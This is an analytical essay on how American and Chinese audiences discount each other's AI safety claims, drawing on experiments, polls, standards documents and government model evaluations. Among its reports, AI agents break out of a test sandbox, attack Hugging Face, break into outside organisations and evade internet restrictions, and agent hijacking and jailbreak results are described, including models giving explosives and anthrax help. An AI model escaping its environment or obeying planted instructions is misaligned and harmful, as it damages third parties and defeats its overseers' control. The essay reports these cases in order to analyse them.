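Suppose that of every 100 plans a leader proposes, 50 favour the leader's own country, 40 are even-handed and 10 favour the other side. An American who ignored the text and went by the name alone should give Reagan's plan a 90% chance of being even-handed or better for the United States. For Gorbachev's plan the chance is 50%. Those figures are close to the 90% and 44% from the street survey, and nobody in the example is biased. (The match is only suggestive, because the survey counted how many people held an opinion, while the example concerns how sure one person should be.)

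The example depends on the text being uninformative, however. A reader who fully understood what each country would give up should rate the plan the same whoever wrote it. Most readers understand only part of this. A short summary of an arms plan may not say which weapons count or who inspects them, and the author has probably thought about those gaps more carefully than the reader has. AI proposals have many similar gaps. If a Chinese official suggested halting training above some amount of computing power, an American would have good reason to ask whether American laboratories would reach the limit first.

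So the discount should shrink as proposals become more specific and listeners more expert. An expert who has read the whole proposal has less excuse than a member of the public for objecting mainly to its source.

The risk of Soviet cheating, a common defence of the discount, doesn't justify giving Gorbachev's plan a lower rating. The plan bound both countries in every version, so that risk was also present when the plan carried Reagan's name. If anything, Gorbachev's authorship should have been mildly encouraging on this point, since a government is more likely to accept terms it proposed itself.

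The experiment on news coverage has the same ambiguity, even though Israel is always the proposal's author. The Palestinians presumably know their own interests, so their acceptance is evidence that the concession gives them a lot. An Israeli who thinks that whatever helps them hurts Israel will then like it less. That belief is often wrong, because some deals help both sides, and a deal on AI accidents that cross borders is a good candidate. But being mistaken about the conflict is different from refusing to consider the proposal.

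To separate bias from inference, an experimenter has to make the speaker's name uninformative. One way is to tell participants that American and Chinese negotiators drafted an AI testing agreement together, and that a coin toss then decided which delegation would present it. A participant who understands this should ignore the presenter's nationality, since it is unrelated to the agreement's contents. Suppose that having a Chinese presenter lowers support for the agreement by 40 points when participants aren't told about the coin toss, and by 15 points when they are. Roughly 15 of the 40 points would then be bias and the other 25 would be inference. The experimenter would also need to check that participants remembered and believed the coin toss, because anyone who suspected that the Chinese side had really written the text would wrongly appear biased.

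A different method suits reports of conduct, such as a laboratory's statement that its model refused 95% of requests for help with a cyber attack. The experimenter could tell participants that an institute they trust had rerun the tests and got the same score. The laboratory's nationality should then make little difference to whether participants believe the score. It could still reasonably affect what they suspect about tests the laboratory left out, so the experimenter should ask about the score and the omitted tests separately.

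Laboratory games can also test whether people trust a signal too much or too little. Yoder and Haynes studied signalling under the security dilemma with trials in an experimental economics laboratory. In a game like this, the experimenter can set what the players stand to gain and how many of them have hostile aims. The experimenter can then work out how far a player should trust a signal and compare that with how far the player does. The game leaves out what Americans and Chinese already think about each other.

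### When the signal is costly and the listener is unwilling

Reactive devaluation concerns proposals, which are easy to make. A costly signal ought to be more persuasive. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this in two survey experiments with members of the American public. The experiments concerned the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

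Iranian concessions reassured people on average, but they had the most effect on those who needed reassurance least, so they drove Americans further apart. Kertzer and colleagues connect this to motivated skepticism, the habit of judging evidence more harshly when it contradicts one's beliefs. Most models treat the cost of a signal as a property of the signal. If these experiments are right, the cost also depends partly on the audience, and a state that wants to reassure a rival has to know whom it is talking to. This is discouraging for AI because the Americans China most needs to persuade already think its safety claims are a ploy, and the same goes for American claims in Beijing.

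Bias may explain less of the pattern than it seems to, because careful updating can also widen the gap between people's beliefs. In the inspection example above, a hawk who started at 0.10 ended at 0.31, and a listener who started at 0.40 ended at 0.73. The gap grew from 30 points to 42, although both treated the evidence the same way.

Unequal treatment is easier to see in odds. The hawk's odds of sincerity rose from 1:9 to 4:9 and the other listener's from 2:3 to 8:3, so both multiplied their odds by four. If the hawk's probability had risen only from 0.10 to 0.15, he would have multiplied his odds by about 1.6, treating the same inspection as much weaker evidence. Even this would not establish his motives, because he might sincerely think that insincere states accept inspections all the time, knowing how to fool inspectors. An experimenter could test this by asking him, before any news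 arrives, how often he expects insincere states to accept. If he says "rarely" beforehand and "of course they accepted" afterwards, motivated skepticism is the better explanation.

Politicians also respond to costly signals, though they differ in how credible they find them. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), by Kertzer, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon, reports a survey experiment on decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how resolved a foreign state appeared, to leaders as well as to the public. How credible a leader found a signal depended on the leader's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience. So a government may not solve the problem by having its most experienced people evaluate a rival's claims. However, the experiment concerned willingness to stand firm, and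 a threat may be easier to believe than a promise of restraint.

In *Quick on the Draw* (2022), an experiment on Americans, Seok Joon Kim found that participants took a small military mobilisation as a sign of hostility but did not take a large withdrawal as a sign of peace. This is consistent with negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. The finding is hard to reconcile with the theory of costly signals, under which a large withdrawal should be more convincing than a small mobilisation because it requires a greater sacrifice.

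It is reasonable to react somewhat more strongly to a rival's hostile acts than to its conciliatory ones. Suppose that 40 of 100 rival states are peaceful and 60 are hostile, and that 5% of the peaceful states and 30% of the hostile ones mobilise troops. Then 2 peaceful and 18 hostile states mobilise, so seeing a rival mobilise should lower the estimated chance that it is peaceful from 0.40 to 0.10. Suppose also that 40% of the peaceful states withdraw troops, and that 20% of the hostile ones do so as a ruse, since troops can be sent back. Then 16 peaceful and 12 hostile states withdraw, so seeing a withdrawal should raise the chance from 0.40 to only 0.57. An unbiased observer would therefore shift by 30 percentage points after a mobilisation and by 17 after a withdrawal.

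But it is harder to defend a listener whose view does not change at all after a large withdrawal. That response makes sense only if hostile states make large withdrawals as often as peaceful ones do, and a large withdrawal makes it harder for a state to carry out a planned attack. The equivalent in AI would be an American official who treats one skipped safety test in Shanghai as proof of bad faith but dismisses a year of published test results as public relations.

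### Trying to see it as the other side does

A popular remedy for misplaced suspicion is to imagine the other side's point of view. An American official who considered chip controls from the Chinese government's position, for instance, might understand why they look aggressive.

Kertzer tested this with Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States, with each public judging the other. The responses fitted the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, but it often made them want to escalate.

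A person who imagines a rival's fear may decide to calm it, or may conclude that the frightened rival is about to race. Their response seems to depend on what they already believed about the rival. In the assurance game above, a listener who was 73% sure of the rival's sincerity still needed a 69% chance that a sincere rival would trust him before he would cooperate. If he imagines how things look from Beijing and puts that chance at only 60%, he will race, even though he now understands China better.

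Abbe (2026) discusses the same remedy in a monograph that brings together behavioural research on culture and bias to examine how Americans and Chinese perceive each other. She wants American policymakers to know more about Chinese habits of judgment, so that they do not assume the other side thinks as they do. But she also warns that perspective-taking and empathy carry risks. These positions are consistent because people who imagine another person's view without knowing much about that person mostly project their own assumptions. An American who asks "what would I do if I were Xi?" may arrive at an answer that reflects American thinking more than Xi's.

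On HKU's *Faculty members* page, Quek also describes an experiment on how one side's words affect the other side's public. During the trade war between the United States and China, he and his co-authors looked for "win frames", ways of describing a retreat that make it feel like a victory. Some of these reduced the public disapproval the Chinese government faced for de-escalating. But when the United States used the same frames about itself, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down.

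Here the speaker affects how people feel about a statement, whether or not they believe it. A Chinese citizen may accept every fact in an American statement and still feel that China has lost. A plausible example is Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that AI talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. Saying so may have helped win Americans' support for the talks, but it made the talks harder for Chinese officials to defend at home.

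### Whether groups do better than individuals

Governments rarely rely on one person to assess a foreign AI claim. A safety institute may look at the technical side, diplomats at the wording and intelligence officers at the motive. When they all meet afterward, their mistakes don't necessarily cancel out.

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large-scale group experiments on reactive devaluation and two other tendencies that make conflict more likely: assuming that harm was deliberate and gambling to avoid a loss. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. Whether a group had a leader or decided as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones, with a slightly higher risk of dissension.

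The finding on diversity deserves some caution because even a varied group of Americans may have learned the same suspicion of the same adversary. Errors cancel out when people make different ones, but people who share an error will mostly confirm it. The result does not imply that a panel with both American and Chinese members would fail in the same way.

Groups may also be slower to change their minds. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues asked people to judge an adversary's resolve, either alone or in groups. Groups started with significantly higher estimates than individuals did and revised them less in response to new information. First impressions may therefore matter more in a small group than any later signal. Revising less could be sensible if discussion had brought out facts that made the first estimate more reliable, but discussion would add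 little if the members had all read the same briefing. Like the Knesset study, this one concerned resolve rather than sincerity, so the finding may not apply to promises about AI. If it does, a committee that decided in 2024 that Chinese safety talk was empty would be hard to persuade otherwise with anything China did in 2026.

The mix of advisers around a leader also matters. Kertzer, Tyler Jost and two others studied 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish 1,134 officials were. Presidents became more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own leanings. Because the study used historical records rather than an experiment, the pattern may partly reflect hawkish advisers gathering where conflict was already likely.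 Still, it suggests that a change of staff could alter how Washington receives a foreign safety claim, even if the claim and the president stay the same.

The public, too, listens more to some officials than to others. In *Armies and Influence* (2024), Jost and Kertzer gave Americans conflicting advice from hypothetical cabinet members with different careers. People deferred heavily to those with military credentials, even on non-military subjects. The public might therefore be more likely to accept a foreign laboratory's test results if one retired general endorsed them than if several computer scientists did, although the computer scientists would be better judges of them.

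### What the polls add

Pollsters mostly ask people for opinions without varying the speaker, so polls show how much suspicion exists and not what causes it.

In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans by the advocacy group American Compass, 70% said that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its military. Sampling error is only about 3 points, but a bigger concern is that the group has an interest in the subject and the wording of such questions can steer the answers. If the figure is roughly right, most Americans would hear a safety claim from DeepSeek or Alibaba as a claim by the Chinese state.

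This suspicion does not rule out support for agreements. A University of Maryland poll found 74% in favour of a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. If both polls describe the same American public, at least 44% must hold both views, because 70 and 74 add up to 144. That figure is rough, since the surveys were separate and the treaty question was not about China alone. People who distrust a rival can still want a treaty, and may want one more if it comes with inspections. But the poll does not show whether support would fall if people learned that China had proposed the treaty, which is the question Ross and Stillinger asked about arms cuts.

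People in other countries discount American claims as well as Chinese ones. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median shares who did were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The United States had a modest lead over China, but in the median country neither had the trust of a majority. Regulating "effectively" depends on both good intentions and the ability to act on them, so a respondent who thought the US government was sincere but gridlocked would give the same answer as one who thought it was lying.

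Most evidence on the Chinese public concerns attitudes to AI itself. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, though online samples in China lean towards educated city dwellers. This suggests another reason why American warnings may fail to persuade people in China. People who find AI useful and unthreatening will doubt a frightening claim about it from anyone, including a Chinese scientist. If a pollster found that Chinese respondents doubted Anthropic's warnings, they would need to ask about the same warnings from a Chinese source before attributing the doubt to the company's nationality.

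Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, came closer to an experiment on AI rivalry in a survey of Americans published in January 2019. They gave people a nationalist case for staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity, then asked about investing in military AI and cooperating with China. The survey dates from before chatbots made AI familiar, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also varied the argument and not the speaker, so it can't show whether a warning about an arms race works less well when it comes from Beijing.

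Politicians who want to follow public opinion on these matters may misjudge it. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and four colleagues compared 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite with 13,687 members of the public, using 24 questions from seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In a paired experiment, they also underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organisations. An American official may therefore reject a joint AI testing scheme in the belief that voters would never accept it, when an endorsement from an international body would have persuaded many of them.

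### From survey respondents to AI officials

Most of the people in these experiments were ordinary citizens, who do not negotiate AI agreements. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer combined 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists overstate the difference in how the two groups make decisions. Where their attitudes differ, it is often because elites are a different mix of people rather than because they know more about the subject.

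That is fairly strong support for using experiments on the public to predict how politicians will react, though it is weaker for people whose technical knowledge helps them judge a proposal. A specialist in AI evaluation can tell from a Chinese laboratory's test report whether the method is sound, so the author's name should matter less to her, but it is unknown whether it does.

How long people have to think may also affect their response. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that quick, intuitive judgment favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought favours diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of texts by Cold War officials. Survey respondents answer in minutes, but a government usually has weeks to consider a proposal. If the argument is right, a survey may overstate how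 hostile the response to an adversary's offer would be in an unhurried negotiation, though probably not in an AI emergency, when officials would also have to decide quickly.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people judge the same AI safety claim from an American and a Chinese speaker. This is the largest gap in the evidence, and filling it would not be expensive. Respondents could read a laboratory's statement that it had held back a dangerous model. The versions would differ in whether the laboratory was in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and in whether a body the respondent trusts had confirmed the statement. To detect whether confirmation shrinks the discount by 10 percentage points, the experiment would need roughly 800 people for each of the four versions, or 3,200 in each country.

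The researcher would also have to decide how much to tell respondents. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), Brutger, Kertzer and three co-authors repeated several well-known survey experiments with varying amounts of detail. Calling a scenario hypothetical made no substantive difference to the results, but adding context weakened the effects. Respondents would therefore probably discount a two-sentence claim from "a Chinese laboratory" more than the same claim at the end of a long technical report. Both versions would be worth testing, since voters mostly see the short version and officials may read the full report.

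## Documents and conduct: Chinese and American safety claims compared with what followed

Participants in an experiment usually know nothing about the government or laboratory whose statement they are judging, but officials can look up its record. They can ask the same four questions about any safety claim, Chinese or American. Did the speaker give anything up to make it? Did the speaker publish evidence? Could outsiders check it? Did it last after the speaker's interests changed or a new government took over? A claim can do well on one question and badly on another. For instance, a laboratory that pauses training loses time and money, but outsiders may be unable to check that it did pause.

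### What Chinese officials have said since 2023

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments." That October the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which backed UN talks on a new international institution for AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino," a large, obvious danger that people ignore. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control of AI, including laws, monitoring and early warning systems.

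All of these appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that argues for an international agreement on AI, and it thinks China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage since at least 2017. The speakers are senior, and MIRI gives a source for each quotation. But an agreement without China would achieve little, so MIRI has a reason to look for encouraging signs. Eleven of the memo's twelve entries record only statements or signatures. The other records the founding of a Chinese counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes.

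The speeches cost their speakers next to nothing, and they are also repetitive. In 2023 Zhang asked for mechanisms to warn of AI risks and respond to them, and three years later Xi was asking for much the same thing. Some work had happened in between. A Chinese standards body issued guidelines for AI emergencies, although according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* they refer to frontier risks only briefly. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China and also tests models itself.)

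The technical documents are better evidence than the speeches. Standards documents mainly guide Chinese engineers and regulators, so a government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to fill them with detail. In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read it as a sign of growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Version 3.0, released a year later, covers models that deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do or acquire resources without permission.

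Even so, the framework doesn't oblige a company to do more as its models become more capable. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law also added a clause on AI but no legal requirements. One reason may be that loss of control is not a top priority. A large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk in a report but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That position is sincere, but it is also a good reason not to expect China to give up much yet to protect against loss of control.

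### An institute that speaks abroad

MIRI lists the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association and dates it to June 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which traces the association's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents, puts the launch in February, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also lists the launch among that winter's events. The founders include Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. They brought together Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry.

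The association represents China in international discussions and advises the government. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it did not test models, unlike the British and American institutes, and it could not require Chinese companies to do anything. Some of its members run their own tests, which range from checks for output that the government considers damaging to China's image to checks on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals.

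Singer and colleagues think the Chinese experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe and that the government backs them mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. If so, the sceptics and the optimists are both partly right. Beijing gained its place in those discussions with little effort, by putting a new name on existing institutions. But it could have chosen less outspoken representatives. It gave a platform to scientists who had been warning about catastrophic risks for years, and they can use their new standing at home as well as abroad.

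Singer and colleagues also proposed testing whether China's leaders would engage with frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments would follow. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and the association hosted its first plenary session on AI safety. The organisers released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI wrote in its *World AI Conference Recap* that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out. China therefore passed the first part of the test, but engaging with safety was easier than making concrete commitments.

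### What Chinese companies promised and what they published

The seventeen Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024 had a foreign precedent to draw on, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, most of them Western, had signed these at a summit in Seoul that May. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models among the sixteen, although the organisers had approached others.

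*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two texts and finds that some of the language is identical. Both sets of companies promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese companies promised more on data security and open-source releases. Only the Seoul companies promised to define red lines, levels of danger that a model must not cross, and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI.

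A Chinese pledge may nevertheless be less voluntary than it looks. The industry ministry guides the consortium behind this one, and an earlier pledge by its members, in 2019 and 2020, contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company that signs may expect its promise to become law.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, nine of which had a result by the day of release. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

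The percentage somewhat overstates the problem. It covers nearly four years before the pledge and counts an obscure early model the same as a flagship. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results, which would keep their promise to test but not their promise to be open. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers, and this finding doesn't depend on how releases are counted. It gave no comparable count for American companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some of their main releases.

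Chinese testers have published some unflattering results. The think tank that gave loss of control a fairly low priority also tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyber attacks. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the organisation reported in May 2026 from its own monitoring platform that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated, and in August that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. People trying to make China look good would not have chosen to publish these findings. CAICT, a state research academy, also runs a formal programme in which companies register their models and earn certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Participation is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can choose not to take part.

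Chinese researchers are also writing more about safety. Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The rise of nearly 60% is probably real, but it is based on only two months. If papers appeared at random around a steady average, a gap this large would turn up about 3% of the time, and conference deadlines make some months busier than others. The research groups are concentrated in universities, so the growth is better evidence about Chinese academics than about the companies that build the models.

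The China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* asks why a country with so many rules for AI publishes so little about its dangers. It responds to an article in *Nature* that praised China as the world's leader in AI governance. The project's staff used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier to get DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make explosives and anthrax. OpenAI had long since blocked the trick, and it closed the staff's accounts for trying it.

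Part of the answer is that China's frontier laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance, while the authorities concentrate on politically sensitive content, according to people whom the Asia Society's researchers met at the 2026 World AI Conference (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). American tests of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, fit this account. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its developer had evidently concentrated on the language that a Chinese regulator would check.

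### What American laboratories paid for

American laboratories have more often taken expensive safety measures, although much of this came after their own systems had caused trouble. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment during a cyber security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found that its models had also broken into outside organisations, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company paused further training of its most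 capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

Losing weeks sets back companies that compete this closely, but it isn't obvious that these pauses would have hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one. A company that cared only about profit would also stop training if its agents were breaking into other people's computers, because it would fear lawsuits and losing customers. The pauses show that the companies will stop when continuing looks dangerous to themselves, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies would do about a danger that falls mainly on others.

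Disclosure is a stronger point in the Americans' favour. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about their incidents although no comprehensive federal law required it. He doubts that a Chinese laboratory would do the same. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The technical papers he read from Chinese laboratories do report some misbehaviour, including agents that exploited network access they already had and, in some cases, crashed internal systems. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or damaged an outsider's systems, either because this hasn't happened in China or because nobody has disclosed it.

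However, the American disclosures were only partly voluntary. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A company in that position can expect its role to come out, and benefits from disclosing it first.

American promises are sometimes no firmer than Chinese ones. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and the Associated Press headline used the word "self-police". It resembles the Chinese pledge of December 2024 in that competing companies promise to be careful and their government approves. The auditor is an improvement on the Chinese pledge if the auditor can publish its findings.

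### Which claims lasted

American policy changed sharply with the presidency. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His administration kept the government's AI Safety Institute but renamed it CAISI, and in its AI Action Plan assigned it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Chinese officials who had accepted American concern about AI safety as sincere in 2024 would have seen the same institute measuring their country's companies as competitors a year later.

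Safety commitments can lapse when a company's interests change, just as they can when a government changes. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The China Media Project, which is critical of Beijing, observes that many frontier companies have abandoned the safety commitments they made at international summits. American criticism of Chinese companies for having no red lines is less persuasive if many Western companies have dropped theirs.

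Anthropic's new condition helps explain why Dario Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace and international cooperation but also for keeping the United States ahead of China. A country with a long lead risks less by slowing down while its rival races, so it needs less trust in that rival to do so. American caution of this kind is sincere, but it depends on China remaining behind. For Beijing, the American lead has the opposite effect, because restraint is more dangerous for the country that is already behind.

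Chinese claims have lasted better, partly because they require less. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 gave Beijing a strong reason to favor growth over caution. Its officials kept talking about safety and launched the new association within weeks, but they didn't have to choose between growth and caution, because nothing they had promised would have stopped a Chinese company from releasing a model. Counting broken promises would make China look more reliable than this evidence warrants, because its promises were too vague to need withdrawing, unlike the specific American promises that were later withdrawn.

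Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, kept a public list of the software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found. Colville reports that the company later removed the list and said that future findings would appear in state databases. State rules govern how Chinese companies disclose such flaws, so a laboratory may be unable to disclose them openly even if it wants to.

### When one government tests the other's models

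The clearest case of one state judging the other's laboratories began on 30 September 2025, when CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI tested two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, someone plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents using frontier American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. In jailbreaking, the user words a forbidden request to get past the model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

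A gap between 94% and 8% is far too large for tone or selective quotation to explain. It depends somewhat on the technique, because American companies have had time to block the common ones, and a newer one might have narrowed the gap. But blocking known techniques is part of what a careful company does. The China Media Project's cruder experiment supports the same conclusion.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, however, presented the results as a comparison of American with "adversary AI." He said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted," a conclusion that would also cover French and Canadian models, which CAISI had not tested. CAISI also combined security, cost, popularity and political content in a single report, so DeepSeek's repetition of Communist Party narratives appeared alongside its vulnerability to hijacking. A Chinese reader could easily take the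 announcement and report for an advertisement, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) featured the "adversary" label prominently. Some readers in the United States took the results as support for what they already believed. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), one reaction begins with the claim that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned."

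CAISI's next report on the company was more careful. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek's new V4 Pro model with American ones and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had made it look only about two months behind. A few of CAISI's scores show where the difference came from:

| Test | DeepSeek published a result? | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
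|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | No | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek did not need to lie to produce a flattering picture. It only had to leave out the tests on which its model did badly, which is what the theory of withheld evidence predicts. (Its developers may also have tuned the model to public tests, since the puzzles come from a semi-private set and CAISI has not published PortBench.)

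This report is easier to trust than the first for three reasons. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which an office that wanted only to make Chinese AI look bad would have left out.

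CAISI was still a little unfair to DeepSeek. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out, the company admits in its technical paper that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months. The real disagreement is therefore between that estimate and CAISI's eight months. DeepSeek deserves some credit for volunteering that it is behind, and CAISI's summary leaves this out.

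In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got through 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, which is worrying in a model that anyone would soon be able to download. The test doesn't show whether the American models would have refused, because the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure what they could do.

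Concordia AI reported in October that Moonshot had limited Kimi's help with cyberattacks. If Moonshot did this because of the joint assessment, a foreign government's test made a Chinese model safer while Chinese and American officials were accusing each other. The company may equally have been responding to its customers or its own regulator.

### How China answered

The best-documented official Chinese replies address charges other than CAISI's measurements. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China opposed drawing ideological lines (Global Times, *China opposes drawing ideological lines*, 2025). Sharper exchanges followed in 2026 over distillation, which is training one model on the output of another. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, and threatened an investigation and sanctions.

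China's commerce ministry replied four days after the joint assessment of Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its spokesperson said that the accusation lacked evidence and amounted to a "double standard." The spokesperson mainly argued that Chinese models can't depend on copying because they appear very soon after American ones and sometimes lead the world. But one would also expect a short interval if a company were copying. The spokesperson then said, without giving evidence, that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models.

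In September three American security agencies repeated their accusation of theft in a joint advisory. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry also told Washington to stop its smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. This exchange does not address whether a Chinese model is easy to hijack. A test result and an accusation of theft call for different answers, but an audience in Beijing that hears both as American attacks on Chinese companies has little reason to separate them.

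Chinese experts have judged American claims more carefully than the ministries have. When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a long-established foreign policy think tank, published an essay on the relationship. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay's contributors cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing and why its risks had become a global problem. So well-placed Chinese readers sometimes accept an American laboratory's warning, at least when it supports a conclusion they like. In this case, the conclusion was that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules.

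Cai Cuihong of Fudan University took a middle position. She wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined by itself. She was objecting to who sets the test, and her objection would stand even if every American result were correct. CAISI's first report, with its political questions and references to adversaries, illustrates her point well.

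CICIR's Liu Chong asks American firms to disclose first. There is a case for this, since they have the most capable models, including Mythos, which China cannot examine. But the request also suits Chinese companies, which have published very little. Someone in Washington could argue just as well that the side with the worse disclosure record should go first, a dispute that simultaneous disclosure would avoid.

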